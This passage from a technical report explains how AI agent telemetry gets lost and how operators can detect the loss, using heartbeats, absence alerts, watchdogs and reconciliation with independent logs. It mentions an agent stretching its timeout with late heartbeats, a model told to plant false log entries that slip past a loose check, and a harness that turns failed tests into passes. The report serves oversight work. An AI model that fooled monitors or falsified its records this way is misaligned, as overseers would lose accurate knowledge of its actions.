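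The documentation of the software company Elastic lists the collector's own counters for spans it accepted, refused, sent and failed to send, and advises operators to look for gaps between accepted and sent. This finds only losses inside the collector. After the burst, the collector would eventually accept 2,048 spans and send 2,048, so there would be no gap. The collector's sending queue can also overflow. For that case, Splunk's *Internal metrics of the Collector* points to a separate count of spans that failed to enter the queue, and to a line in the collector's log about dropped data.

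The library keeps its counters in the memory of the process they describe and exports them only at intervals. As long as the process keeps running, a late export still carries the correct running total. If the process crashes ten seconds after the burst, the counters are lost along with the 2,048 queued spans, so all 5,000 spans are gone and so is the evidence of an overflow. Having another program read the counters regularly helps, because the last reading survives the crash, but anything counted after that reading is still lost.

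### Between the process and the database

A collector that runs short of memory refuses new data. The sender then has to keep its spans and try again. If its queue fills up before a retry succeeds, spans are lost on the agent's machine even though the collector caused the problem, so operators have to check both the sender and the collector to see what happened. OpenTelemetry's *Internal telemetry* lists running totals for data that a collector dropped through throttling and for data it dropped as invalid.

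Retries help only while the sender has room to store the data. An older Microsoft log collector never stops retrying, but the wait between attempts grows to as much as 8.5 hours, and the collector discards its oldest data once its buffer is full (100 MB by default). How long a buffer lasts depends on how much data flows into it. According to MySQL's *Agent Backlog*, a page in the manual of a database monitoring product, the product's 10 MB buffer lasts up to 40 minutes when it monitors one database and up to 4 minutes when it monitors ten. By the same arithmetic, a buffer tested with one AI agent on a laptop will last a tenth as long on a server running ten.

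Records can also disappear when the process that sends them stops while the rest of the system keeps working. The security company WatchGuard's *Managed Services Update on M365 Monitoring Interruption* (2026) describes a background task that delivered Microsoft 365 telemetry to the company's monitoring service and did not run correctly for 56.5 hours in January 2026. Only some detections depended on this task, so analysts kept receiving the others.

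Some records are lost because of what they contain. If one span holds data that the exporter cannot convert for sending, the export may fail, and the processor then has to drop the whole batch, including up to 511 good spans. Long records may also be cut short, because a span can hold only 128 events (timestamped notes) by default. If a developer attaches each of an agent's 300 messages to one span as an event, the library may keep the first 128 and discard the other 172. It should print a warning in its local log, once per span, and it has to make the number of discarded events available to exporters. The span still arrives and counts as delivered, but it covers less than half of the conversation.

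A local warning is little use if the agent ran in a temporary container that its operator deletes when the task ends. Transcripts can disappear similarly. Container resets cut short some transcripts from the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face.

### Records that arrive and still go unseen

A record can reach the database and still be invisible to the analyst, for example when a field has been renamed and a dashboard filters on only one of the names. A change of format can also send data to the wrong place. The software company Graphisoft republished what appears to be a March 2025 incident notice for Microsoft's Azure cloud, which describes how engineers deployed a new version of a service to one cluster of machines in Western Europe. The new version changed the format of a cache shared with other clusters in the area. Their older code could no longer read the cache correctly, so the service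 misrouted customers' metrics. This went on for just over four days before a customer reported it. The engineers restored the service less than an hour and a half after finding the cause.

Late data causes a less obvious gap. Suppose a program compiles a report at 10:05 on everything that happened between 9:00 and 10:00. A span from 9:50 that arrives at 10:20 misses this report, and its timestamp keeps it out of the next one. The span is in the database, but no report ever includes it. Datadog described such delays in *Periodic network interruption communicating with multiple Azure regions* (2025) and warned that they might also set off false alerts.

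Records from long-running agents are especially likely to arrive late, even on a perfect network. The library sends a root span when the run ends, so the root span of a run that lasts from 9:10 to 15:10 arrives six hours after its start time. An hourly report that selects runs by start time will miss every long run unless someone reruns the report later. How long to wait depends on the system. When Knowles tested Microsoft's audit log, she waited 24 hours before treating an event as missing.

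Finally, databases delete old records on schedule. Microsoft raised the default retention of its audit logs from 90 to 180 days after a 2023 break-in at its email service, as Help Net Security's *Microsoft lost some customers’ cloud security logs* recounts. An operator can compare two sources only as far back as the shorter retention period allows. If the operator keeps a billing ledger for a year but transcripts for 30 days, someone who finds a bill in June for an unknown run in March can no longer look up the run's transcript.

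### Losing records on purpose

Operators also discard records deliberately. OpenTelemetry's *Sampling* argues that a team does not need all its traces if the large majority of requests succeed at an acceptable speed, and keeping everything costs money. OpenTelemetry's library keeps every trace by default, so sampling starts only when someone turns it on, and that person may well have been thinking about web traffic rather than agents.

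With head sampling, the tracing library decides whether to keep a trace when the trace starts. It treats part of the random trace identifier as a number and keeps the trace if the number reaches a threshold. For 1% sampling, the threshold is set to keep about one trace in a hundred. Honeycomb, which sells observability software, explains that using the identifier lets separate programs make the same decision about all the spans in a trace. With OpenTelemetry's default settings, a sub-agent's spans are kept or dropped along with those of the agent that called it, so if the library drops the root span, it also drops the spans of every agent further down the chain of delegation.

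A 1% sample of traces is enough to estimate a common error rate. Suppose a fleet makes 100,000 runs, each with its own trace, and 5% of them fail. The sample contains about 1,000 runs and about 50 failures. The standard error of the estimated rate is √(0.05 × 0.95 / 1,000), or 0.7 percentage points, so the estimate will usually be between 3.6% and 6.4%, which is precise enough to distinguish a rate of 5% from one of 15%.

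But if exactly one of the 100,000 runs deleted a customer's database, the chance that the sample includes it is 1%. Random sampling gives a rare event no better odds than any other. If the event occurs in *k* separate traces, the chance of keeping at least one is

P = 1 − 0.99^*k*

which is 9.6% for 10 traces and 63% for 100. It takes 299 to reach 95%. Put the other way round, an analyst who finds no such event in the sample can't rule out that nearly 300 runs contain one.

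Sampling is even more likely to lose evidence that agents are working together, because that evidence is spread across several traces. In the earlier example, 40 unrelated coding agents each write a file to the same shared folder. A 1% sample has a 33% chance of keeping at least one of their traces, but only a 6% chance of keeping the two or more that an analyst needs to show that different agents used the folder.

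Honeycomb notes that head sampling cannot select traces by their errors or total duration, since neither is known when the trace begins. Tail sampling can, because the software decides after it has received all or most of a trace's spans. An operator might keep every trace with an error and 1% of the rest. In the fleet above, that would save all 5,000 failed runs and about 950 successful ones. The failure rate calculated from those traces would be 84% unless the operator counted each successful run 100 times.

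Tail sampling has two weaknesses for agents. It reliably keeps only the traces that match a rule someone thought to write. A rule that looks for errors would miss the scheduling agent that cancelled an appointment too early, and the software would discard 99% of such traces. The software also has to hold all of a trace's spans until it decides whether to keep them. A web request takes seconds, but an agent can run for hours, so the software must either store hours of spans or decide before the run ends.

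MLflow's *Sampling Strategies for Distributed Systems Observability* recommends full traces for agents. MLflow makes a tool for recording such traces, so it has an interest in recommending them, but the arithmetic also favors full traces when the purpose is to find rare events. A sensible compromise might be to sample the traces used for performance figures and separately keep a short record of every run and every consequential action. Sampling drops records at a known rate. OpenTelemetry's newer sampler writes its threshold into the context that travels with each trace it keeps, so an analyst can work out how many runs each one stands for. When records are lost because a queue is full, the remaining traces contain no such information.

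### Microsoft's missing security logs, September 2024

In September 2024 Microsoft lost part of the security logs that customers of its cloud services use to detect break-ins. The fault was in a monitoring agent, an ordinary program that collects and uploads logs, not an AI agent. The losses began at 23:00 UTC on 2 September, according to Microsoft's preliminary review, quoted by Help Net Security. Microsoft noticed the problem on 5 September. It told customers that the losses ended on 19 September, but for some services they continued until 3 October, according to Digitpatrox's *Microsoft warns it lost some customer’s security logs for a month*.

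The review, which Digitpatrox quotes at length, describes how a repair caused the loss:

1. Microsoft changed its log collection service to deal with a limit in that service.
2. After the change, the service sometimes told monitoring agents to switch to a new upload address several times in quick succession, while an upload to the old address was still under way.
3. This caused a deadlock, in which parts of a program wait for each other indefinitely. More and more of the uploading threads got stuck, until the agent could send nothing.
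4. The rest of the agent worked normally. It went on collecting logs and saving them in a cache on its own machine.
5. Restarting the agent cleared the deadlock, and the agent then uploaded its cache. But where the cache had filled up before the restart, the agent had already overwritten its oldest entries, and nobody can recover those.

The cache made this far less damaging, since any machine that someone restarted in time lost nothing. It also made the loss depend on how busy each machine was, because the busiest machines produced the most logs and filled their caches first.

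The affected services included Entra, which handles sign-ins, Sentinel, which analyses security events, Azure Monitor, Azure Virtual Desktop and several others. Customers' applications stayed up throughout. Alerts that customers had built on the missing data may have failed to fire, and customers who saw fewer alerts that month may have taken that as a good sign.

A customer could not have detected such a fault just by checking that the monitoring agent was running, because it was still running. The customer would have needed an alert that fired when uploads stopped arriving. Billing data might not have helped either. Azure Trusted Signing, a service that signs software, recorded too few signatures and also underbilled customers, which suggests that Microsoft computed the bills from the same incomplete data. Billing records are therefore an independent check on logs only if they do not depend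 on those logs.

Around 19 September, engineers began restarting agents or servers periodically, which only partly solved the problem. Microsoft later told Cybersecurity Dive that it had rolled back a service change. Petri's *Microsoft Loses Over Two Weeks of Security Logs for Cloud Services* reports that Microsoft also updated the monitoring agent and planned to monitor the health of its logging, close gaps in its end-to-end tests and move critical services to a central system for log data. Those plans address the right weakness, because Microsoft had followed its normal procedure for safe deployment and still missed a failure in which every service kept running and only the logs stopped arriving.

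Microsoft said it had told all affected customers, but the security researcher Kevin Beaumont knew of two that had lost data and not heard from the company. Only people with one of two administrator roles could read Microsoft's *Multiple Services* (2024), the notice that announced the final review. This may be part of the explanation, because the analysts who relied on the logs could easily have missed the notice.

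### Missing file names in Copilot's audit log, 2025

The second Microsoft case involves an AI assistant, and no network or server failed. Microsoft 365 Copilot can read a company's documents to answer an employee's question, and the company's audit log should show which files it used. *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2025) explains that in some circumstances Copilot still produced an audit event, but the event lacked the name of the file.

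Zack Korman of the security training company Pistachio found the gap by chance on 4 July 2025. In Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*, he writes that he was trying to trigger audit records to test a product when he noticed they were unreliable. He could tell because he knew which file Copilot had just read. Someone with only the log would have seen an ordinary event with an empty field, and a count of events would have been correct. In Nian and colleagues' terms, the log covered the action, but the record's fidelity was poor.

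Korman reported the problem to Microsoft the same day. By 10 July Copilot's behaviour had changed, and on 2 August Microsoft told him that a full fix would follow on 17 August. According to heise online's article *AI assistant*, Michael Bargury, a founder of an AI security company, had already described the logging errors at the Black Hat security conference in August 2024, a year before Microsoft fixed them.

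It is unclear how many records lacked a file name. Korman argues that any organisation that used Copilot before 18 August 2025 probably has an incorrect audit log. His own experience shows that the gap could occur by accident, but not how often it did. Microsoft classified the flaw as "important", one level below "critical", and told him that it did not plan to inform customers. That decision is hard to defend for a flaw in an audit log. Microsoft applied the fix itself, so customers had nothing to install, but they needed to know that their existing records might be wrong. Without that notice, a hospital that had to show who had opened a patient's file would go on treating its log as complete.

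After the fix, Office 365 for IT Pros asked Copilot to summarise a document under the conditions that had caused the problem, and the audit record named the files. This single independent test shows that the fix worked in that case, but it doesn't rule out other cases where the problem remains. The fix also doesn't add file names to events that Copilot had already logged without them. With 180 days of retention, a customer who started checking on 18 August 2025 would have had records back to 19 February and would already have lost the events from the first six months after Bargury's talk.

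## How can an operator notice that an agent has stopped reporting?

To notice that an agent has stopped reporting, an operator has to decide in advance which signals should arrive and when, and set an alert for when they don't. Most alerts compare a number with a threshold and don't fire when no number arrives unless someone sets them up to. A customer with an alert for stopped uploads could have caught Microsoft's log loss of September 2024.

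### Why a threshold alert stays quiet

Prometheus is a widely used open-source monitoring system. At regular intervals, it fetches ("scrapes") measurements from each program on its list and stores them as time series, or sequences of timestamped values. A companion program, Alertmanager, sends notifications.

Suppose an operator wants an alert when more than 5% of a service's agent runs fail, and writes the Prometheus rule `agent_failure_ratio > 0.05`. Prometheus regularly evaluates the rule and keeps only the series whose latest value is above 0.05. According to Prometheus' *Alerting rules*, the alert is active only while at least one series remains. No series remains if the failure ratio is 2%, or if the service has crashed and has no failure ratio at all, so there is no alert in either case.

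Grafana, which makes dashboard software, gives an example of an alert on response times in two regions. One region's series is missing for two hourly readings while the other looks normal, and the alert never fires. The missing region also disappears from graphs and averages. According to Prometheus' *Querying basics*, Prometheus marks a series as stale when a scrape no longer returns it, and queries then leave it out.

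If an alert is already firing, lost data can look like a recovery. Suppose 30% of runs are failing, the alert is active, and then the whole service crashes. The alert rule now returns nothing, so the alert ends. Alerts also end when Prometheus itself goes down, because it has to keep re-sending active alerts to Alertmanager, and each one carries an end time after which Alertmanager stops treating it as active. Robust Perception's *Configuring Throttling and Repetition* explains that the end time exists for this case. Splunk's *Auto-clear alerts* describes an optional setting that resolves an active alert once its series has had no data for a chosen time. This suits a machine that someone retired on purpose but not an agent that crashed.

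### Alerts on missing data

An operator can detect a missing series with Prometheus' `absent()` function, which returns the value 1 if no matching series exists and nothing otherwise (Prometheus, *Query functions*). Prometheus writes a series called `up` for every target it scrapes, with 1 for a successful scrape and 0 for a failed one. The rule `absent(up{job="agents"})` therefore fires when Prometheus has no agent server left to scrape.

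However, it fires only when every agent server is gone, so it stays off even if 499 of 500 vanish. The rule `up == 0` catches individual servers, because Prometheus itself writes the zero when a scrape fails. *Practical Alerting from Time-Series Data*, a chapter of Google's book on running reliable services, describes the same idea in Borgmon, an internal Google system that Prometheus resembles. Borgmon records whether each target responded, so engineers can use a failed collection as a signal.

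Checking for `up == 0` works as long as the silent server stays on Prometheus's list of targets. Many operators let this list update automatically as machines come and go. If a crashed server drops off the list, Prometheus soon marks its `up` series as stale, and `up == 0` matches nothing for that server.

An operator could write a separate absence rule for every agent, but Grafana warns that this is unreliable where instances constantly appear and disappear. The *Absent Metrics Operator* automates part of the work by generating an absence alert for each metric that existing alert rules use. These alerts can detect the loss of a whole metric, but not the loss of one agent among hundreds. Prometheus can't determine which sets of labels are meant to exist, according to Robust Perception.

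A time series may also be missing because the event it counts has not happened yet (Volz, 2023, *Dealing with Missing Time Series in Prometheus*). For example, a counter of failed runs, split by agent version, may have no entry for a new version until that version first fails. An absence alert on that counter would fire even though no run of the new version had failed. Absence alerts therefore need a signal that every live agent produces continuously.

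A rule that detects missing metrics can stop working when it is moved to another product. Elasticsearch, a search and analytics database, has an `absent_over_time()` function, as Prometheus does, but Elastic's *Range vector functions* says that it examines only series already in the data, so it can't flag a metric that is missing altogether.

For a fleet, the simplest reliable rule is probably to compare the number of agents the scheduler lists as running with the number that are reporting, and to alert when they differ. If the scheduler lists 500 agents and 493 are reporting, the alert fires because seven are missing. This one rule covers every agent, including those that started a minute ago, provided the scheduler's count doesn't come from the telemetry.

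### Heartbeats and how long to wait

A heartbeat is a signal that an agent sends at regular intervals, so that a missing one can trigger an alert. Agents need one because they produce their ordinary records at irregular intervals. An agent that waits ten minutes for a long build finishes no spans in that time, so without a heartbeat it looks the same as an agent that has crashed.

The operator has to choose how many missed heartbeats in a row should trigger an alarm. Call this number *k*. If the network loses each heartbeat independently with probability *p*, a healthy agent misses *k* in a row with probability *p^k*, so a fleet of *N* agents produces about

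false alarms per interval = *N* × *p^k*

With 10,000 agents, one heartbeat a minute and a 1% loss rate, this gives:

| Misses needed (*k*) | False alarms per interval | False alarms per day | Time from crash to alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | About 140,000 | Up to 1 minute |
| 2 | 1 | About 1,400 | 1 to 2 minutes |
| 3 | 0.01 | About 14 | 2 to 3 minutes |
| 4 | 0.0001 | About 1 a week | 3 to 4 minutes |

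Requiring one more missed heartbeat before an alarm makes false alarms a hundred times rarer and delays detection by one interval, which is worthwhile for most fleets. Sending heartbeats more often as well seems better still. If each agent sends one every 30 seconds and *k* = 4, an alarm comes at most two minutes after a crash, the same limit as with one a minute and *k* = 2, but the fleet has about one false alarm every three and a half days instead of 1,400 a day.

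Those figures hold only if heartbeats are lost independently, and real losses often share a cause. If the network loses no heartbeats at random but fails for the whole fleet for 14.4 minutes once a day, the average loss rate is still 1%. But each agent now misses about 14 heartbeats in a row, and all 10,000 trigger an alarm whether *k* is 2 or 10. If losses were independent, the chance of a given agent missing 14 in a row would be 10^−28. Sending heartbeats more often doesn't help either, because each agent then misses more of them during a single outage.

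According to Google's chapter, physical sites "share fate due to networking" and tasks share fate through their configuration files. An operator can therefore group missing heartbeats by site, host and configuration. One notification that 2,000 agents at a site went silent together is far more useful than 2,000 separate ones, and it points to the probable cause. Alertmanager can also suppress the individual alerts while the site-wide one is active. Some agents may have crashed during the outage, so the operator should check afterwards that all 2,000 came back.

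A network fault can set off an alarm for an agent that is still running. That alarm is false only if it is meant to detect crashes. If the agent sends its records over the same network, those records aren't arriving either, and an operator who wants complete records needs to know they are missing.

An operator can add each silent agent to the missing count on the status report and reserve urgent notifications for large or clustered losses. Auditors need the full count because one silent agent in 10,000 may be the one that matters to an investigation. It is still sensible to avoid waking engineers for every isolated or brief failure. Google calls alerts on single-machine failures unacceptable at its scale because they are too noisy to act on. Robust Perception's *For Clause* recommends waiting until a problem has lasted at least five minutes before an alert fires.

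### Crashed or merely slow

No timeout can prove that a silent agent has crashed. In an asynchronous system, there is no upper limit on how long a message or a step of computation may take, so nobody can reliably tell a crashed process from a very slow one (Chandra and Toueg, 1996, *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems*).

A monitor with a ten-minute timeout cannot distinguish an agent that crashed just after its last heartbeat from one that is running normally but whose next heartbeat will take eleven minutes to arrive. At the ten-minute mark, the monitor has received the same messages in both cases, so it must classify both agents the same way and will be wrong about one of them. A longer timeout has the same problem if a heartbeat is delayed beyond it.

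Chandra and Toueg therefore allow failure detectors to make mistakes, and describe them by two properties. Completeness requires that a detector eventually suspects every process that crashes. Accuracy limits how often it suspects processes that haven't crashed. A detector could be complete by permanently suspecting every process, or accurate by never suspecting any, but neither would be useful.

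A failure detector can be complete in this sense even when the records are badly incomplete, for example when no agent crashes but the harness fails to log half the tool calls. Chandra and Toueg also assume a fixed, known set of processes, so their guarantee doesn't cover an agent missing from the operator's list.

Timeouts work because delays on real networks usually have practical limits. The paper outlines a scheme for finding the right timeout. If a heartbeat arrives from a process that the monitor already suspects has crashed, the monitor clears the suspicion and lengthens the timeout for that process. In many practical systems, premature alarms about at least some processes eventually stop. However, longer timeouts delay the detection of later crashes, and an agent could lengthen its own timeout by deliberately sending late heartbeats, so an operator should probably set a maximum.

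How long to wait before raising an alarm also depends on what the alarm triggers. Chandra and Toueg contrast their approach with Isis, a toolkit that forces a suspected process out of the system even if it was healthy. Those mistakes are serious, so Isis needs timeouts close to the worst-case delay, whereas a detector whose mistakes only slow the system down can use timeouts close to the average. For agents, two minutes may be fine if an alarm only moves a run into the "missing" column. If the alarm makes the scheduler start a replacement, a longer wait may be safer, because a premature alarm could leave two agents paying the same invoice.

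### When the agent is alive but its records are not arriving

A heartbeat shows that some part of the agent's software is running, but not that the agent is making progress or that its actions are being recorded. Developers often send heartbeats from a separate background thread, because the main one may be waiting for a model's reply. That thread can keep sending them after the agent is stuck. The programs that lost Microsoft's logs in 2024 could also have sent normal heartbeats, since only their uploads had stopped.

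An operator can learn more by having the agent send two heartbeats, one directly to the monitor and one through the same queue and collector as its records.

| Direct heartbeat | Heartbeat sent with the records | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Arrives | Arrives | The agent is alive and the path for records is open |
| Arrives | Missing | The agent is alive but its records are stuck or lost |
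| Missing | Arrives | The direct channel has failed |
| Missing | Missing | The agent crashed, is very slow, or lost its network |

Even when an agent's heartbeats and records both arrive, a tool call that nobody instrumented leaves no record. The harness could add a running count of tool calls to each heartbeat, so that the server can compare it with the number of records received. If the count is 310 and the server still has 290 records after a few minutes, 20 are missing. But a harness that discards a rejected call without saving it, as SWE-agent did in Dai and colleagues' tests, may not count it either.

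### Runs too short for a heartbeat

Many agent runs end before a heartbeat is due. A monitoring system that scrapes once a minute has a one-in-three chance of catching a run that lasts 20 seconds. An operator also can't tell from a timeout whether a run finished as expected or stopped early, because the heartbeats stop in both cases.

For jobs on a fixed schedule, Prometheus' *Alerting* recommends an alert when the job has not succeeded within a limit that allows time for at least two full runs. For a job that starts every four hours and takes one hour, the limit would be ten hours. This suits an agent that tidies a database every night, though it deliberately tolerates a single failed run. It can't work for agents that people start whenever they need one, because no one knows when the next success is due.

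For each of those runs, the launcher (the scheduler or parent program that starts the agent) should write one event at the start and one at the finish. If the agent wrote its own events, a crash while loading would leave no trace, and a later crash would leave no finish event. The launcher should save the start event before it starts the agent. Otherwise, a badly timed failure can leave an agent running with no start event. With the correct order, the worst result is a start event for an agent that never ran, which someone can investigate.

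Each start event should include a run identifier, the agent's version and a deadline. Suppose a launcher records 1,000 starts in an hour and later records 985 finishes for those runs. Of the 15 runs still open, 3 are overdue, and 38 of the finished runs have no telemetry. The operator can examine these 41 runs and see whether most of them used the same version.

If a launcher crashes while 40 agents are running, all 40 will have start events but no finish events, even if their work went well. A launcher also covers only the agents it launches. When an agent starts sub-agents inside its own process, the harness is the launcher and has to write their start and finish events, so the finish events can be lost if that process crashes.

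### Gaps in the numbering

Operators can use start and finish events to account for whole runs, and sequence numbers, like those on Claude Code's events, to account for the records within a run. The harness should number each event on creation, before the event enters any queue, so that a later loss usually leaves a gap. The numbers also reveal duplicates, which can occur when a sender retries a delivery that had succeeded.

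A gap in the event numbers doesn't always mean that an event was lost. Events can arrive out of order, so the server has to wait before it reports a gap. Deliberate sampling also leaves gaps unless the software numbers only the events it decides to keep.

Because numbering starts at zero, the server can detect that the beginning of a run is missing, but a lost ending leaves no gap in the numbers. How much this matters depends on how the records disappear. If a run has 200 events and the network loses 1% of them at random, it loses two on average. The server misses only the losses that form an unbroken series at the very end, about 0.01 events per run on average, so it can detect more than 99% of the losses. If the process crashes with its last 100 events still in the queue, the server can't detect any of those losses from the numbers.

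The remedy is to send the latest event number by another route. On an orderly exit, the harness can pass its final number to the launcher, which adds it to the finish event. To cover crashes, each heartbeat can include the latest number. If the last heartbeat contained 412 and the server holds events only up to 405, the seven events from 406 to 412 are missing. The number of events after that heartbeat is unknown, but it could be as high as 120 if the agent produces two events a second and sends one heartbeat a minute.

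### Monitoring the monitoring system

All of these alarms depend on a working monitoring system. If Prometheus stops, it can't report missing agents, and an operator may take the lack of alarms to mean that every agent is reporting. A short outage can also leave no visible gap in query results. A contributor to the Prometheus mailing list explains in *Why don't I see gaps in instance vectors* (2022) that queries look back up to five minutes for the latest value, so they fill the gap with old data.

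The usual remedy is an alert that always fires. PromLabs' *End-to-End Watchdog Alerts* suggests a rule based on an expression such as `vector(1)`, which is always true. It works as follows:

1. Prometheus evaluates the rule and sends the alert to Alertmanager.
2. Alertmanager repeatedly notifies a service outside the organisation.
3. The outside service restarts a timer at each notification.
4. If the timer runs out, the outside service contacts the staff by its own route.

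The outside service matters because a fault can also disable the internal checks. PromLabs gives the example of an organisation whose whole network loses its internet connection. An internal monitor might detect the outage but be unable to send an alert to anyone.

This arrangement depends on how often the alert repeats and where its notifications go. According to Robust Perception, Alertmanager waits four hours by default before it repeats a notification. The outside timer then has to be longer than four hours, so monitoring could be down for that long before anyone is notified. The operator should set a much shorter interval for this one alert. The operator should also check the alert's destination. According to *Always Firing Alerts*, a page in the documentation for Yellowbrick's database, the product sends its permanent alert to a null receiver, which produces no notifications. This avoids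 noise, but an outside service would receive nothing unless the operator changed the setting.

The permanent alert keeps firing even if every agent has stopped reporting, because its expression, `vector(1)`, uses no data. It shows only that Prometheus can evaluate rules and that notifications get out, so the operator still needs absence alerts to detect failures earlier in the pipeline.

The outside service can fail as well. If it and the internal system are each down 0.1% of the time for unrelated reasons, they are down at the same time for about 30 seconds a year. If both run on the same cloud provider, they may well go down together for hours, so the outside service should share as little as possible with the system it monitors.

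### Planted test events

An operator can test the whole path from agent to status report by having a test agent perform a known action and checking that it was recorded. For example, the agent could read a file whose name contains a random code, and a separate program could then search the database and the status report for that code. If the code doesn't appear in both within, say, ten minutes, something on the path is broken. Prometheus's alerting guidance recommends one such end-to-end test over separate alerts on each component.

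Stapelberg (2015) set up a small version of this for his own alerts. His monitoring emails a test alert every day, and each morning a script on Google's servers checks that his mailbox contains two test messages from the last two days. Google does something similar with a program called Prober, which sends requests to a service as a user would and checks the contents of the replies. Engineers can aim it at both the service's public address and the servers behind it, which helps them locate a fault. An operator of agents could likewise look for the test code at the collector and again in the database.

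Checking what events contain matters as much as checking that they arrived. A test that only counted events would have missed the gap that Korman found in Copilot's audit log.

A few tests will reveal a complete failure but probably not a small loss of records. If the path loses 1% of records at random, the operator would need 299 tests for a 95% chance of noticing. Tests also cover only the path they take. A test agent on a server running last month's software doesn't check a new version on another server, so the operator should run tests on every kind of host and after every update. The software should treat test events exactly like real ones until the final report, where a label can keep them out of the totals.

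The operator can test the silence alarms by killing a test agent halfway through a run. With heartbeats every minute and *k* = 3, the run should appear as missing within about three minutes.

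## How can the records be checked for agents and actions that are missing?

Silence alarms miss agents that the operator doesn't expect to hear from, and actions left out of a run that otherwise reported normally. To find both kinds of gap, the operator can compare the telemetry with evidence of the same activity from a system that the agent's software doesn't control. Accountants call this reconciliation, as when they match a company's books against its bank statements.

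### Matching two records

Suppose an organisation's coding agents propose changes to its software by opening pull requests on a code-hosting service. The harness records each one as a tool call, and the service keeps its own audit log. The operator can check one day's telemetry in five steps:

1. Choose the independent record. The service's log is a good choice because nobody can open a pull request without going through the service.
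2. Decide which fields identify the same event in both records (the matching key) and how far apart the two timestamps may be. A call near midnight may fall on different days in the two records, so the search should extend a few minutes into the neighbouring days.
3. Match entries in both directions, from the service's log to the telemetry and back.
4. Sort the leftover entries by what could explain them.
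5. Find the cause of each group, using other records if necessary.

The result might look like this:

| Where the entry appears | Entries | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Both records | 396 | The records agree |
| Service's log only | 11 | A known run crashed before it sent its telemetry |
| Service's log only | 2 | A person used the agents' account |
| Service's log only | 3 | None found |
| Telemetry only | 5 | The service refused the request |
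| Telemetry only | 3 | The harness sent the same entry twice |
| Telemetry only | 1 | None found |

The service has 412 entries and the telemetry has 405. The totals differ by only 7, but the telemetry may lack as many as 14 pull requests that agents opened, because extra entries in the telemetry offset part of the shortfall. Agents opened between 407 and 410 pull requests, depending on whether they opened the three unexplained ones, so coverage of this action is between 96.6% and 97.3%. The one unexplained entry in the telemetry also needs attention, because either the harness recorded a pull request that never existed or the service's log has a gap.

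A shared identifier is the best key for matching records, as it is for joining agents' logs. Without one, the operator has to match by time and content. For example, Zhao and colleagues use the recipient and a fingerprint of the attachment to match one email across the agent's log, the mail gateway and the server that issued the permission. The three entries fall within four seconds of each other. Matching by time gets harder as traffic grows. If 412 pull requests arrive at random times during a day, a ten-second window around one of them contains another about 5% of the time. At 50 database queries a second, the same window contains about 500 queries.

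When an agent's record is checked against an outside ledger, each entry in one should match only one entry in the other. Dai and colleagues learned this when they gave a model their matching rules and asked it to add false entries to agents' records without detection. Their check tested only whether each sentence in a record also appeared in the ledger, so the model copied genuine sentences, and all 35 copies passed. A stricter check, which let each ledger entry support only one record entry, caught all 50 of the model's attempts in the next round. It also wrongly flagged 2 of 21 clean records from one harness, where the looser check had flagged none.

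The operator should settle the checking rules before reading the records. The rules need exemptions for harmless differences, such as an error message that the harness writes itself, but an operator who has already seen the records may add an exemption for every awkward result. In one test by Dai and colleagues, the exemptions they had named beforehand left false alarms on 37 of 115 clean records. Their full list left only 1, but that result is unconvincing alone because they wrote part of the list after reading those records. They then committed their rules before making 84 new runs, and the check for invented entries raised no false alarms.

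The independent record may have gaps too. Zhao and colleagues describe an email for which no record of permission survives, because a storage migration destroyed the server's log for that hour. They leave open whether the email was a violation and report the lost log as a separate finding. An operator who counted every missing permission as a violation would blame agents for faults in the record-keeping.

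### Which independent record to use

No single record covers everything that agents do, and each shares some gaps with the telemetry.

| Independent record | Gaps it can reveal | Gaps it shares with the telemetry |
|---|---|---|
| Launcher's list of runs | Runs that sent nothing | Agents that people start another way; sub-agents inside a run |
| Identity and credential logs | Agents that obtained access but sent nothing | Agents that use a person's login or a shared key |
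| Model gateway and billing | Unrecorded model calls; unlisted agents | Agents that use a local model or a private account |
| Tools' own audit logs | Unrecorded actions with outside effects | Actions in tools that keep no log |
| Network records | Connections from machines with no known agent | Machines outside the network; local models |

The launcher's list is usually the easiest to match against the agents' records, because the launcher can give each run an identifier that the harness adds to every record. But the list doesn't include individual actions. It is also not independent if the launcher writes to the same disk or collector as the agents, because one fault can then remove both the list and the agents' records.

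Identity logs can reveal missing runs because an agent usually needs a credential to use a protected service. If the authorization server issued credentials to 520 runs yesterday and only 505 of those runs appear in the telemetry, the operator needs to account for the other 15. Some of them may never have used their credentials, since a credential shows only what an agent was allowed to do.

This check needs a separate, short-lived credential for each run, which is still uncommon. API Evangelist, a site that rates companies' programming interfaces, says almost all the providers it scores let agents authenticate with a long-lived key. An agent with such a key can work for months without requesting anything from the authorization server. If 40 agents share the key, the service they call can't tell them apart either.

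A model gateway is a server that passes calls from agents to a language model. If the operator blocks every other route to the model, the gateway's log covers unlisted agents as well as known ones. The ledger that Dai and colleagues kept outside the harness included such a log. In the runs with rules fixed in advance, they altered 66 copies of records, and comparison with the ledger exposed 64 of the alterations. The model provider's own copies of all 708 model calls in those runs matched the ledger exactly. Provider copies are especially useful when an auditor doesn't trust the operator, who could have changed the ledger.

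Billing records are less informative. If a bill covers 1,000 million tokens and the telemetry accounts for 940 million, 6% of the usage is unexplained. If the bill contains only daily totals, it can't show which runs used those tokens.

Logs of model calls also show only what passed between the harness and the model. Dai and colleagues built a harness that changed a failed test result to a pass before it reached the model or the log, so the log contained the false result too. The second part of their ledger recorded which programs ran on the machine and whether each returned a success or failure code. It exposed the change in all 11 runs in which a test failed and the harness reported a pass.

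Tools' logs are probably the best evidence of consequential actions, such as payments and deletions. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) notes that companies that provide tools have their own reasons to keep logs, such as preventing abuse. These logs often identify the account that acted but not the agent, so Zhao and colleagues could not tell who had sent the fourth email in their example. They recommend that the mail gateway also record which program sent each message.

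The operator should compare the contents of entries where possible, because a check of only the tool and time would pass the shallow database log that Nian and colleagues describe.

Network records can cover machines with no monitoring installed, but *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) identifies four limits. The records show a connection but not the program behind it, so an approved application and an unapproved script that call the same provider look alike. Laptops spend much of their time on other networks, which the records don't cover. A model that runs on the laptop itself produces no outside traffic, and newer encryption can hide the name of the server a program contacts. Network records are therefore better for finding agents to investigate than for counting them.

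### Agent identifiers and inventories

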